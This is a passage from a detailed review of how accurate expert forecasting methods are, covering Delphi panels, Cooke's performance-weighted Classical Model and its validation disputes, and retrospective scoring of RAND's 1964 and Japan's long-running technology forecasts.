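Specialists may gain less from Delphi rounds than students do. When Dalkey's groups started out very accurate, feedback tended to move them away from the truth, and specialists may well start closer to it than students estimating the number of telephones in Africa. Specialists have also often read the same papers and made the same assumptions, so if everyone on a panel wrongly expects a trend to continue, seeing one another's numbers won't reveal the mistake. On the other hand, specialists are more likely to have facts worth exchanging.

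In *The Performance of Forecasting Groups in Computer Dialogue and Face-to-face Discussion*, Brockhoff tested bank staff on their own field. In 1973 he recruited 32 from banks in Kiel, Germany, and asked them about interest rates, share prices and foreign trade. Some questions concerned figures from about six months earlier, and others were forecasts, mostly for the next six months. Four Delphi groups answered over five rounds on a computer.

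| Group size | Typical forecasting error, round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28% | 28% | 35% |
| 7 | 44% | 43% | 36% |
| 9 | 25% | 16% | 16% |
| 11 | 12% | 10% | 10% |

In Brockhoff's study of bankers, three groups ended up more accurate than they began and one ended up less accurate, although the spread of answers shrank on at least 80% of the forecasting questions in every group. The differences between rounds were not statistically significant. Brockhoff saw no point in going beyond three rounds. The bankers' ratings of their own expertise did not identify the most accurate among them.

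His results also cast doubt on using factual questions as a stand-in for forecasts. Of the four groups, the group of seven did best on facts and worst on forecasts, and the opposite was true of the group of eleven. This could be chance, since there was only one group of each size and at most ten questions of each type.

The bankers also met face to face, and the results again differed between factual questions and forecasts. The answer a group agreed on was usually better than the median of its members' private answers on factual questions, but worse on forecasts in all four groups.

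Real technology surveys are even less like laboratory experiments, in which a student may have 20 questions and a few minutes for each. *A critical evaluation of 42, large‐scale, science and technology foresight Delphi surveys* (Belton, Cuhls and Wright, 2022) reports an average of about 2,000 participants, with up to about 450 items to answer.

### An experiment that could settle it

For a decisive test, researchers would recruit specialists from several fields, assign them to panels at random and ask for forecasts that resolve within a year or two. Everyone would first answer privately. Some panels would then answer again without feedback, while others would first see the group's numbers, see both the numbers and the reasons, or hold an open meeting. The researchers would compare the accuracy of each panel's final average and median with that of its first average and median, which would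 include the answers of anyone who later dropped out.

The main obstacle to testing whether Delphi rounds improve on a simple average is sample size, because each panel counts as only one observation. Bolger and colleagues calculate that a study needs about 60 panels per condition to have a good chance of detecting a moderate effect, so comparing panels of five with panels of nine would take 840 people. At that rate, a study with four conditions and panels of seven would take 1,680 specialists, though comparing each panel with its own first round should reduce the number somewhat.

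One proposed design needs fewer participants because each person responds to answers collected earlier from others, so one person replaces a whole panel. This would cut the number of participants from 840 to 120, plus perhaps 60 more to supply the earlier answers. But it measures whether individuals improve, and the error identity shows that individuals can improve without the pooled forecast improving. Researchers would also have to pool the revised answers and score the result, and even then they would learn only about short-term forecasts.

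## Whether past scores show which experts to trust

The bankers in Brockhoff's study rated their own expertise, but those ratings did not identify the most accurate forecasters. Cooke's Classical Model instead scores experts on seed questions, so it helps only if the experts who do well on those also do well on the questions that a decision depends on.

### From ten answers to a weight

Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, sets out the arithmetic. A typical study has about ten seed questions. An expert's 5%, 50% and 95% values divide the possible answers to each one into four intervals, and if she is well calibrated, the true values should fall into those intervals with probabilities

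p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

The analyst works out the shares of true values that actually fell into each interval, s, and measures how far s is from p with a quantity called relative entropy:

I(s,p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

I(s,p) is zero when the shares match p exactly, and it grows as they move apart. An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. If the expert's probabilities are right and the N questions are independent, 2N·I(s,p) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a variable with that distribution exceeds the expert's value of 2N·I(s,p). A score near zero means that, if her probabilities were right, chance would rarely produce a mismatch this large.

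Here are four invented experts with ten seed questions each:

| Expert | True values in the four intervals | 2N·I(s,p) | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| Ben | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |
| Carla | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| David | 0, 0, 9, 1 | 13.9 | 0.003 |

Anna's 90% ranges missed two true values, which is unremarkable, and her score is the highest possible on ten questions. Ben's ranges missed six, so he is badly overconfident. Carla's ranges contained every true value, and her score is slightly lower than Anna's because they look slightly too wide. David's ranges contained nine of the ten, about as many as they should, but the true value was always above his middle value. The score therefore penalises consistently guessing too low as well as giving ranges that are too narrow.

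The information score measures how narrow the ranges are. For each question, the analyst takes the span that covers all the experts' answers and the true value, and adds a margin at each end, usually 10%. An expert's score on that question is

p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄),

where r₁ to r₄ are the shares of the span that her four intervals take up. (For quantities that vary by orders of magnitude, the analyst measures the span on a logarithmic scale.) The information score is the average over the questions. If the span runs from 0 to 100, answers of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and answers of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15. Halving the range roughly doubles the score.

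An expert's weight is then

weight = calibration score × information score,

unless her calibration score is below a cut-off, in which case her weight is zero. The analyst tries different cut-offs, keeps the one whose combined forecast has the highest product of calibration and information, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose Anna's information score is 0.55 and Ben's is 1.15. Anna's product is 0.46 and Ben's is about 0.002, so Ben would get less than 1% of the weight even without a cut-off. Narrow ranges can't rescue him, because calibration scores in a real panel differ by orders of magnitude while information scores typically differ by a factor of about three.

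The last step is to average the experts' whole distributions using these weights. Averaging their percentiles gives a different result. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the percentiles with equal weights gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts thought very unlikely.

The cut-off can exclude most of a panel. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* describes 11 fisheries experts who answered seed questions about Lake Erie. Their calibration scores ran from 0.000002 to 0.76. The best cut-off gave all the weight to the expert with the highest calibration score, although two others, with calibration scores of 0.62 and 0.53, had higher products of calibration and information. On a long test, a perfectly calibrated expert is equally likely to score anywhere between 0 and 1, so the gap between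 0.53 and 0.76 is almost no evidence of who is better, while a score as low as 0.000002 is strong evidence of a worse expert.

Cooke replies that giving an expert zero weight doesn't mean rejecting her, because a smaller group of experts already captures what she would add. In the carp study, the top scorer kept all the weight no matter which single seed question the analyst removed.

### How well specialists know their own uncertainty

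The evidence comes from studies that Cooke's group at Delft University of Technology made public. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) describes 45 panels that clients had paid for, with 521 experts and about 67,000 judgments. More than 40% of the judgments concern volcanoes and dams, and about 30% concern nuclear safety. The early studies used between 4 and 77 experts and between 5 and 55 seed questions.

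The 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015 are more uniform and better documented. Colson and Cooke found that 233 of the 320 experts in these studies had a calibration score of 0.05 or below. If all the experts had been well calibrated, about 16 would have scored that low by chance. More than half scored below 0.005, and about a third below 0.0001. In a later collection of 49 studies that includes these 33, about three-quarters of 530 experts scored below 0.05.

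David's case shows that an expert can score low without being overconfident. But narrow ranges are probably the main cause of the low scores here, because widening the ranges largely fixes the problem. Averaging the distributions of experts who disagree produces a distribution wider than most of the individual ones. The equally weighted average scored at least 0.04 in all 33 studies, although most of the experts included in it had failed individually.

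Most panels had at least one expert who scored well. About two-thirds of the 33 studies had two or more experts who scored above 0.05, one had twelve, and about a fifth had none. Cooke and colleagues report that in the larger collection, the best and worst experts' scores in a study usually differ by a factor of 10,000 or more.

Easier ways of identifying good experts have not worked well. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' rankings of one another matched years of experience and publication records but not measured performance. Another team weighted experts by how often other scientists cited them, and some of the resulting forecasts had unacceptably poor calibration.

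### Clemen's objection

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared performance weights with equal weights on the seed questions in the same 33 studies. Performance weights had a higher product of calibration and information in all but one study, typically more than three times as high.

That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the analyst had used the same questions to set the weights and had chosen the cut-off to maximise the same product. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), Robert Clemen tested the method on questions not used to set the weights. He left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of the 14 studies he tested. If each method were equally likely to win in any study,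 performance weights would do at least that well about a fifth of the time.

Clemen compared equal weights to an index fund, which stock-market gurus never seem able to beat. In *Response to discussants* (Cooke, 2008), Cooke accepted that this was the most important issue Clemen had raised. He checked half of Clemen's figures and confirmed them. But he argued that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights, because removing a question helps the experts who got it wrong.

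Cooke later illustrated the bias with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, both have done equally well, so they get equal weights and the combined forecast is 50%. If a tester leaves out one of the tails, the first expert appears to have done better and gets four times the other's weight, which raises the combined forecast for heads to 68%. The tester then checks that forecast against the omitted tail, to which it gives only a 32% chance. Likewise, each head gets only a 32% chance when it is the toss left out. Over all ten tosses, the likelihood of the results under these forecasts is about a hundredth of what it would be under the original 50% forecast.

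The bias has such a large effect only because the weights are unstable. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) reports a panel on how radioactive material spreads through the air, with 23 seed questions. One expert's weight ranged from about 0.41 to 1 depending on which single question the analyst removed. A client would have had good reason to ask how much the choice of questions had affected the panel's result.

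### Tests on held-out questions

A fairer test leaves out several questions at once. Cooke took 13 studies with at least 16 seed questions each, split the questions in half, and used the experts' scores on each half to weight their answers to the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. He put the chance of that at about 0.1% if the methods were equally good. However, the two comparisons from each study involve the same experts, so they are not fully independent.

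In 2014, Justin Eggstaff and two colleagues tried every possible way of dividing the seed questions. Colson and Cooke then ran a corrected version of their program on the 33 newer studies. They preferred to set the weights with 80% of the questions, because weights based on only a few questions vary widely and differ greatly from those the study used. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies.

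| Test | Comparisons | Performance weights ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen, one question left out at a time | 14 studies | 9 |
| Cooke, half the questions left out | 26, from 13 studies | 20 |
| Eggstaff and colleagues, every split | 62 studies | 45 |
| Colson and Cooke, 20% left out | 33 studies | 26 |
| Cooke and colleagues, 20% left out | 49 studies | 42 |

The last two rows overlap, since the 49 studies include the 33. Lin and Cheng got a less clear result from the test. Leaving out one question at a time, they found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies, but none when they extended the work to 40. Colson and Cooke point out that some of Lin and Cheng's figures differ widely from those in the original studies.

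The advantage also shrinks on new questions. In the 33 studies, the typical ratio between the two products fell from 3.4 on the questions that set the weights to 1.4 on the held-out ones. The remaining advantage came entirely from narrower ranges. Across the 49 studies, the average calibration score on held-out questions was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. Cooke and colleagues consider this a small loss of calibration, worth accepting for much more informative forecasts.

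Testing experts on only a few questions may be a bigger drawback than it looks, because very short tests can reward overconfidence. With ten seed questions, leaving out 20% means testing on two. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster halves all her ranges. If her uncertainty follows a bell curve, her 90% ranges will contain the truth only about 60% of the time. On two questions, her average calibration score falls from about 0.56 to 0.33, but her information score roughly doubles, so the product of the two scores rises and she appears to have improved.

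Overconfident experts are less likely to score well on longer tests. In Cooke's simulation of a five-question test, a perfectly calibrated expert had an average calibration score of 0.50, while one whose 90% ranges contained the truth 60% of the time averaged 0.23. That drop is enough to cancel the gain from halving the ranges. His half-and-half comparisons, which used at least eight test questions each, are therefore better evidence than their small number suggests. Performance weights still won in 22 of the 33 newer studies when the analyst used half the questions for testing, with a typical ratio of about 1.3. So the advantage is probably real, but it is modest and doesn't appear in every study.

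The seven studies in which equal weights did better on held-out questions include some of the method's best-known applications, such as the 2013 estimate of sea-level rise from melting ice sheets and work on eruptions in Iceland and volcanic hazards around Naples. Colson and Cooke suggest that an analyst who sees this pattern in a study might choose equal weights for it, which seems sensible.

The presence of a very well-calibrated expert on the panel best predicts whether performance weighting succeeds. In the 49 studies, the product for performance weights was typically about 2.1 times that for equal weights when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and 1.2 times otherwise. The number of experts and seed questions mattered less.

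The tests support the general method more than any particular set of weights. A 2018 panel on ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions, which gives 560 ways to choose 13 questions for setting the weights. Eight experts received some weight under at least one of these choices, and for seven of them, the weight ranged from zero to 100% depending on which questions were chosen.

### Better best guesses

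A decision maker who only wants a single number may not care about calibration. Cooke and colleagues therefore also looked at how close the middle value of each combined forecast came to the truth, over 570 predictions. They compared three methods:

- averaging the experts' middle values, which is what people usually do with best guesses;
- averaging the experts' whole distributions with equal weights, then taking the middle value;
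- doing the same with performance weights.

Compared with the first method, asking for ranges and averaging the distributions cut typical errors by about 32%, and adding performance weights brought the cut to about 39%. Most of the benefit therefore came from asking experts how uncertain they were, which needs no seed questions.

For example, the organisers asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The true number was 200. The experts' median estimates averaged 533, but both ways of combining their distributions gave medians close to 200. One very high estimate pulls up the average of the medians but has much less effect on the median of a combined distribution.

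The extra gain from performance weights is less certain. An early experiment that Cooke mentions in his reply to Clemen found no significant difference between the two kinds of weights on this measure. Eggstaff's team found that performance weights gave the closer middle value in 74% of about 75 million held-out predictions, but the total is that large only because the program reused the same few thousand answers in every possible split.

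### Whether differences between experts are luck

Held-out tests are weak because they split an already short list of questions. Cooke and colleagues instead used the whole list to test the random expert hypothesis, the assumption that differences between experts' scores are only noise.

If that were true, it wouldn't matter which expert had given which answer. So the researchers shuffled the answers to each question within each panel, creating made-up experts who might have one person's answer to the first question and somebody else's to the second. They did this 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies and compared the shuffled panels with the real one.

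When one panel member misses nearly every time and the others rarely do, shuffling the answers among the experts spreads her misses across the panel. No shuffled expert then scores as badly as she did, and few score as well as her colleagues. If the real panel has more extreme scores than almost all the shuffled ones, its members really do differ in accuracy.

The real panel's average calibration score was in the top 5% of shuffled results in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected by chance. Cooke and colleagues put the probability of this happening by chance at less than one in a trillion. They also estimate that the random expert hypothesis might hold in about a fifth of the studies, where the experts may all be about equally good or equally bad.

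The calibration results distinguished the worst experts more clearly than the best, because chance was less likely to produce scores as low as the worst experts' than scores as high as the best experts'. This fits the carp study, where the seed questions gave strong grounds for ignoring one expert but almost none for choosing among the top five.

Cooke and colleagues think this result also refutes the case for equal weights, but ten questions may still measure skill too poorly for performance weights to help. In Cooke's simulations, a badly overconfident expert, whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time, outscores a perfectly calibrated one 14% of the time on ten questions and 24% of the time on five. The overconfident expert also has a 46% chance of scoring above 0.05 on ten questions. Only the held-out tests measure whether weighting improves the forecast.

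### Seed questions and the unknowns that matter

All of this evidence concerns seed questions. Shuffling shows that some experts are consistently worse than others across one set of questions, and the held-out tests use performance on one part of that set to predict performance on another. An organiser wants to know how well experts estimate quantities that nobody can look up.

The subject of the seed questions matters. Colson and Cooke cite early research showing that specialists do no better than other people on almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, and that their scores on these do not predict their scores in their own field. They recommend drawing seed questions from unpublished data, reports that are about to come out, or unusual breakdowns of existing figures. Finding such questions takes work, and in the 2018 ice-sheet study, agreeing on the best set often took longer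 than generating the questions.

In a study of invasive species in North America's Great Lakes, the seed questions closely matched the target questions in subject, but they did not test long-range forecasts or estimates under hypothetical conditions. Nine experts answered 13 seed questions about 2006, including the weight of fish landed by commercial boats and the number of days people spent fishing for sport, before government agencies had published the figures. The 41 target questions asked for the same kinds of quantity in 2025, and for what they would have been in both years if ships had never brought in foreign species.

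The forecasts for 2025 closely resemble the seed questions but have a much longer horizon. The questions about lakes without invaders, by contrast, are hypothetical. An expert may know the fishing statistics very well and still misjudge what would have happened to the fish, and nobody will ever observe the answer.

Only two of the nine experts received any weight, because the other seven had calibration scores below 0.001. Weighting all nine equally gave similar central estimates, but ranges that were 34% wider on average. If performance on the seed questions was a poor guide to performance on the target questions, the narrower ranges would be falsely precise.

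Experts in the carp study had to forecast what would happen if Asian carp became established in Lake Erie, but 14 of the 15 seed questions were about fish already living there, such as how much walleye the lake held and what the yellow perch ate. The other was about Asian carp catches in a waterway outside the lake. Knowing the existing food web would surely help with the forecast, but questions about it don't test whether someone can predict how it would respond to a new species.

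Cooke and Goossens ask the client whether an expert whose seed answers were badly wrong and overconfident should have as much influence as one whose answers were accurate and precise. Most people would say no, and that seems right for the worst scorers. Giving ranges that are too narrow looks like a habit, and a habit is more likely than detailed knowledge of perch diets to carry over to an unfamiliar question. The case for giving one expert all the weight because of a slightly better score is much weaker. It is weaker still for events without precedent, including the AI catastrophes that later panels have considered, because few known quantities resemble them.

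The direct test is to wait until the target quantities become known and score those forecasts too, but researchers have almost never done this. Colson and Cooke report that researchers later observed the targets in only two of the 45 studies up to 2006 and in none of the 33 that followed. Many targets are decades away or purely hypothetical.

Researchers should now be able to compare some of the Great Lakes forecasts for 2025 with official figures for fishing and water use. They could then check whether the two experts who got all the weight did better than the seven who got none. One panel with a handful of related targets could not settle the argument, but the comparison would test the weights on the questions they were meant for.

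## How technology forecasts fared after ten to thirty years

Most of the dates that RAND's panels named in 1964 have now passed, so anyone can check those forecasts directly, without seed questions.

### What the 1964 panels got right and wrong

Gordon and Helmer sent each panel four questionnaires, about two months apart, and condensed the answers into descriptions of the world in 1984 and in 2000. The space panel's short-term forecasts did well. It predicted a worldwide system of communication satellites for 1968, and one was running in 1969. Its members also agreed closely on developments they expected within 15 years, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the space programme's firm timetable.

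In a 2020 retrospective for RAND, Bauman mentions artificial organs and oral contraceptives among the successes. The contraceptive forecast was a weak test, because the science panel expected a pill or some other cheap and simple method by about 1970, and American doctors had been prescribing the pill since 1960.

The forecast for 1984 also included a permanent base on the Moon and crewed flights past Mars and Venus. The forecast for 2000 included a crewed landing on Mars, power from fusion, and regional weather control beyond the experimental stage. None of this has happened.

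The automation panel's worst miss shows that a panel can converge on a wrong answer. Its organisers first asked when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, then replaced this with the clearer question of when a machine would be able to understand a standard IQ test and score above 150. The middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025 in the third round, with a median of 1995, and from 1984 to 2000 in the last round, with a median of 1990. No computer could do it until the 2020s, which was within the third-round range but outside the final one.

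Several panels also named the year by which they were 90% confident an event would have happened. That year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the even-chance year, so an event with an even chance by 1984 would have had a 90% chance by 2000. The panellists had therefore allowed for long delays. A few forecasts made with 90% confidence will normally miss, but the Moon base and the planetary flights are decades overdue even by these later dates.

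Population is easier to judge, because the panel's forecast can be compared with the trend in past growth. The panel's median forecast for 2000 was about 5.1 billion people, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. In the early 1960s the world's population was growing by roughly 2% a year. Continuing at that rate from 3.1 billion in 1963 gives about 6.4 billion in 2000, which is much closer. By 2026, though, the same calculation gives nearly 11 billion, when the actual figure is a little over 8 billion. The panel correctly predicted that growth would slow, but expected it to happen too early.

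### Forty years of Japanese surveys

Japan's national Delphi surveys are the longest series of this kind. Each of the first five, published between 1971 and 1992, questioned 1,300 to 2,500 respondents over two rounds on 644 to 1,149 possible developments in the next 30 years or so. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports how twelve expert panels graded these five surveys at the end of 2009. The panels judged that about 70% of the developments had been fully or partly realised.

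Some of the early topics look impressive now. The 1971 survey forecast a worldwide real-time system for booking transport and hotels by 1980, and direct data exchange with overseas databanks by 1987. The surveys repeatedly described services that the internet now provides, although nobody used that word.

Medical forecasts were more mixed. The 1992 survey put the development of an HIV vaccine in 2003, and in 2009 the graders marked it unrealised because of technical difficulty. A way to stop cancer from spreading kept receding:

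| Survey | Forecast date for preventing metastasis |
|---|---|
| 1977 | 1993 |
| 1982 | 1999 or 2003 |
| 1987 | 2002 or 2005 |
| 1992 | 2007 or 2011 |

The later surveys have two dates because the topic appeared under both medicine and life science. In the ninth survey, experts expected a drug to be developed by 2023 and to reach general clinical use by 2032. For more than 30 years, the expected solution was usually 15 to 20 years away. When a forecast slips by about a year every year, planners can infer that the problem is hard but learn very little about when it will be solved.

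Experts can also be far too cautious. In the sixth survey, published in 1997, they predicted that livestock would be cloned from ordinary body cells in 2015. They had answered just before scientists in Scotland announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997. Dolly was born in July 1996, so the experts may well have been forecasting something that had already happened. The 1971 survey had come closer, with a forecast of 2000 for cloning laboratory animals by a similar method. Yokoo blames the use of medians, which can hide the forecasts of the few respondents who see a breakthrough coming.

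Results also varied by field. A relatively high share of topics in health, life science, environment and security was at least partly realised, and a high share in information technology was fully realised. Forecasts for transport and energy did poorly.

Solar cells show why a low score for energy is hard to interpret. The 1971 survey forecast a solar material with more than 20% efficiency by 1984, and the graders counted that as realised. The 1987 survey then forecast large-area cells of the same efficiency made from amorphous silicon, a cheap, non-crystalline form, by 1998. The 1992 survey moved the date to 2004, and the graders still marked it unrealised in 2009. Manufacturers later made cheap panels with more than 20% efficiency, but from crystalline silicon. The experts had chosen the wrong material, an error that matters much more to a company investing in amorphous silicon than to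 a government planning its electricity supply.

### Fewer full successes in later surveys

The 70% figure combines topics that had very different lengths of time to come true. A Japanese tabulation, *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*, instead compares the surveys by checking each one roughly 20 years later.

| Survey | Year graded | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
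|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The share of topics fully realised fell from 28% to 10%, but the share at least partly realised rose from 64% to 68%. The fall doesn't necessarily mean that the experts got worse at forecasting. Respondents expected 24% of topics to be realised in the short term in the first survey, but under 2% in the fifth, and topics expected later are less likely to be fully realised within 20 years.

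The share of topics about a technology coming into wide use also rose, from 19% in the first survey to 27% in the fifth. Whether these forecasts come true depends on social conditions as well as engineering. Because it is hard to say when something has become widespread, graders often rated them "partly realised".

### Why a 70% realisation rate is flattering

The realisation rate is the share of forecast developments that had happened by the time of a later check. In the Japanese surveys, most of that share consists of forecasts graded as partly realised, meaning that some of their contents had come true or that they had come true from some points of view. On that basis, graders in 2009 gave partial credit to a forecast that researchers would work out the link between thought and the activity of brain cells, and to another that human efforts would help bring the earth's heat budget into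 balance. A reader who takes "realised" to mean "came true" would probably not count either one.

The graders were also experts, drawn from the panels of the ninth survey in the same series. They had no obvious reason to cheat, but their grades would either support or undermine the tradition they worked in. Sackman objected in 1974 to this kind of comparison between one set of opinions and another. The problem would be smaller if the original topics had contained numbers that an outsider could look up.

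The choice of topics also affects the success rate. The 1964 science panel listed only inventions it considered feasible, and the weapons panel dropped 26 of its 58 proposed systems, mostly because members thought them infeasible or ineffective. A list filtered this way should have a fairly high success rate even if nobody on the panel can forecast dates. The success rate also leaves out important inventions that nobody proposed. Gordon and Helmer admitted that their study could not be expected to uncover unexpected breakthroughs.

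Some biases make the forecasts look less accurate. Yokoo points out that the Japanese surveys sometimes included deliberately ambitious topics and rival technologies that could not all succeed. The graders could also be strict. They marked as wrong a 1992 forecast that car navigation using optical-fibre gyroscopes would be in wide use by 2004, because car navigation had come to use satellite positioning instead.

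The assessment's most serious omission is that it did not compare forecast dates with actual ones, because the organisers found it difficult to say exactly when many topics had been realised. Suppose one panel had forecast a set of inventions for 1980 and another had forecast the same set for 2005. If 70% of them existed by 2009, both panels would have had a realisation rate of 70%, even though a government that relied on the first might have wasted 25 years of funding.

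### Experts against trend lines

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked whether the forecast dates were right. She worked for the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology, and the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy commissioned the review. Her team took 761 assessable forecasts, made at least ten years ahead, from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. They could establish what had happened for 435 (57%) and dropped 12 outliers from the statistical analysis, leaving 423.

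A forecast counted as a hit if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon before or after the predicted date. A forecast made in 1970 for 1990 has a 20-year horizon, so the event had to happen between 1984 and 1996. About 36% of the forecasts were hits.

| Method | Hits | Forecasts | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 38 | 78 | 49% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 15 | 36 | 42% |
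| Models | 41 | 107 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 40 | 128 | 31% |
| Expert opinion | 10 | 58 | 17% |

The table omits two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each. If trend analysis and expert opinion were equally good, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between the top and bottom rows only about once in 10,000 tries.

The choice of documents is a more likely explanation for the difference than chance. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from Gordon and Helmer's report. The quantitative trend forecasts came from three documents: a NASA outlook for space (68% hit rate), a United Nations forecast of urban and rural population (43%), and a UN outlook for agriculture (20%). City populations change slowly and statisticians count them regularly, so forecasters can extend a past trend, which they can't do for fusion reactors or Moon bases. The review shows that one famous Delphi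 did badly, but not whether the cause was the method or the difficulty of the questions.

Mullins's team may also have graded that Delphi too harshly. The examples she gives from it are dated 1984 or 2000, the years of Gordon and Helmer's two summaries. Each summary lists selected major developments that the panels expected by that year, some of them well before it, but her rules treated "by 1984" as a forecast of 1984. The space panel, for example, forecast a satellite system for 1968, and it arrived in 1969. Graded from the 1984 summary, that forecast would be wrong by 15 years instead of one.

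Mullins concludes that every method did better than an uninformed guess, but her figures don't support this for the expert forecasts. Her hypothetical guesser picks a random date between 1 and 36 years ahead for an event that is equally likely to happen in any of 59 years, and scores a hit 21% of the time. The experts scored 17%. The statistical test shows only that this is not low enough to prove the experts worse than the guesser. However, the guesser has an easy task because its events always happen eventually, and it would score no hits on inventions that never arrive.

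Ten-year forecasts were hits 34% of the time, and forecasts of more than 20 years 37% of the time. These rates are not directly comparable because the window for a hit widens with the horizon, from seven calendar years for a ten-year forecast to 19 for a 30-year one. Mullins calculated that random guesses would be right about 12% of the time at ten years and 32% at thirty. The ten-year forecasts therefore did nearly three times as well as guessing, while the longest ones did only slightly better than guessing.

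This fits an earlier study by the same firm, published by Fye and colleagues in 2013. It covered 300 technology forecasts and began as work for the US Defense Department. Mullins reports that this work and a 2012 extension found that forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were less accurate than shorter ones, and that forecasts based on quantitative information were more accurate than the rest. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) considered the 2013 study's methods particularly transparent, but thought all the retrospective studies it found had serious limitations.

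### A famous forecast made without Delphi

Other forecasting methods can also have poor long-range accuracy. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes how Richard Albright later had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was at least as good as "a good prediction of innovation that has materialized". About 45% of the forecasts met that standard.

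The best-rated forecasts included widespread use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. The judges disagreed most about vaguely worded items, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

A rate of 45% is not bad for guesses about the next 33 years, but Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected a much higher one. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates that these innovations were very likely, a statement that could mean several things. They also gave a second list of "less likely" possibilities, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Muehlhauser reads this as a range of about 17% to 83%, so the innovations on the first list, being likelier, would have to be above 83%. On that reading, Kahn and Wiener were much more overconfident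 than ordinary people answering general-knowledge questions.

The gap between Albright's 45% and Japan's 70% doesn't show that Delphi works better, because the lists were different and the Japanese graders gave partial credit. Mullins's team applied its stricter rule to 32 forecasts from the book Albright graded and counted 12 (38%) as hits. That is more than double the rate for Gordon and Helmer's report, but this comparison is also weak because the two works forecast different things.

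### Too early or too late

Mullins found that long-range forecasts were equally likely to be too early or too late. But her team could measure the error only for the events that had happened, 236 of the 423. An invention that still hasn't arrived has no date to compare with the forecast, so the calculation excludes the most over-optimistic forecasts.

The effect is largest for expert opinion. Only 19 of the 58 events had happened, on average about six years before the date forecast, perhaps partly because of the way the team treated "by 1984". Over-optimism was probably the more common error, because the other 39 events had not happened by the time of the review. The experts look too cautious if only the 19 are counted. *Should we trust the oracle?* (Kreling, 1977) reports a smaller check with a similar result, in which participants in a 1969 Delphi were asked to review their own predictions.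 They had been over-optimistic, and many had become disillusioned with the project.

In the Japanese surveys, whether topics were realised earlier or later than forecast depended on the field. Respondents to the 1992 survey expected 46 life-science topics to be realised after 2010, but graders judged that 29 of them had been at least partly realised by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two topics were realised early. Counting partly realised topics exaggerates the difference between fields, because all 13 topics that Yokoo lists as more than five years early were only partly realised. The cloning of Dolly the sheep, however, was a complete and unexpected success.

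Cost probably explains some of the difference. The graders often named it as an obstacle in energy, transport, construction and space, where even a working technology needs funding for very large projects. A laboratory can clone a sheep without funding on that scale. An official using such a forecast might therefore reasonably add some years to the date for a large engineering project and prepare for a biological technique to arrive early. This rule of thumb comes from only one country's surveys, though, and should not be applied mechanically.

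### What a fair test would need

Open Philanthropy found it difficult to learn much from past long-range forecasts. Many were too vague to judge, and others were precise but hard to check. Few included a confidence level, and most had no baseline for comparison.

The baseline is the easiest of these problems to fix. For a fair comparison, a panel and another method must forecast the same events from the same year, with the same information. The other method could be a trend line, a statistical model or a group of non-experts. The 1964 population forecast comes close to this, and the trend line was more accurate than the panel after 36 years and less accurate after 62. Settling which method is better would take more than one such case, but a few hundred could be enough.

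Open Philanthropy says the ideal test of long-range forecasting would be a series of experiments that try several methods on many questions of different kinds, and notes that each experiment would take at least ten years to produce results. The organisers would also have to write down in advance what counts as a forecast event happening, and keep forecasts that something will not happen, which the retrospective studies mostly lack.

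Researchers need probabilities as well as dates to calculate a Brier score, which measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. The 1964 science panel gave probabilities for 49 possible breakthroughs, but the published report gives only the median and quartiles of the years by which panelists thought each breakthrough had an even chance of happening. If the completed questionnaires survive in an archive, researchers could now score most of the panel's forecasts.

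## How health and security panels fared

Most health and security panels give probabilities or numerical ranges, so researchers can score the forecasts once the forecast period ends. Researchers could check several panels' COVID-19 forecasts within months. Security panels are harder to judge because most of the attacks they considered have not happened.

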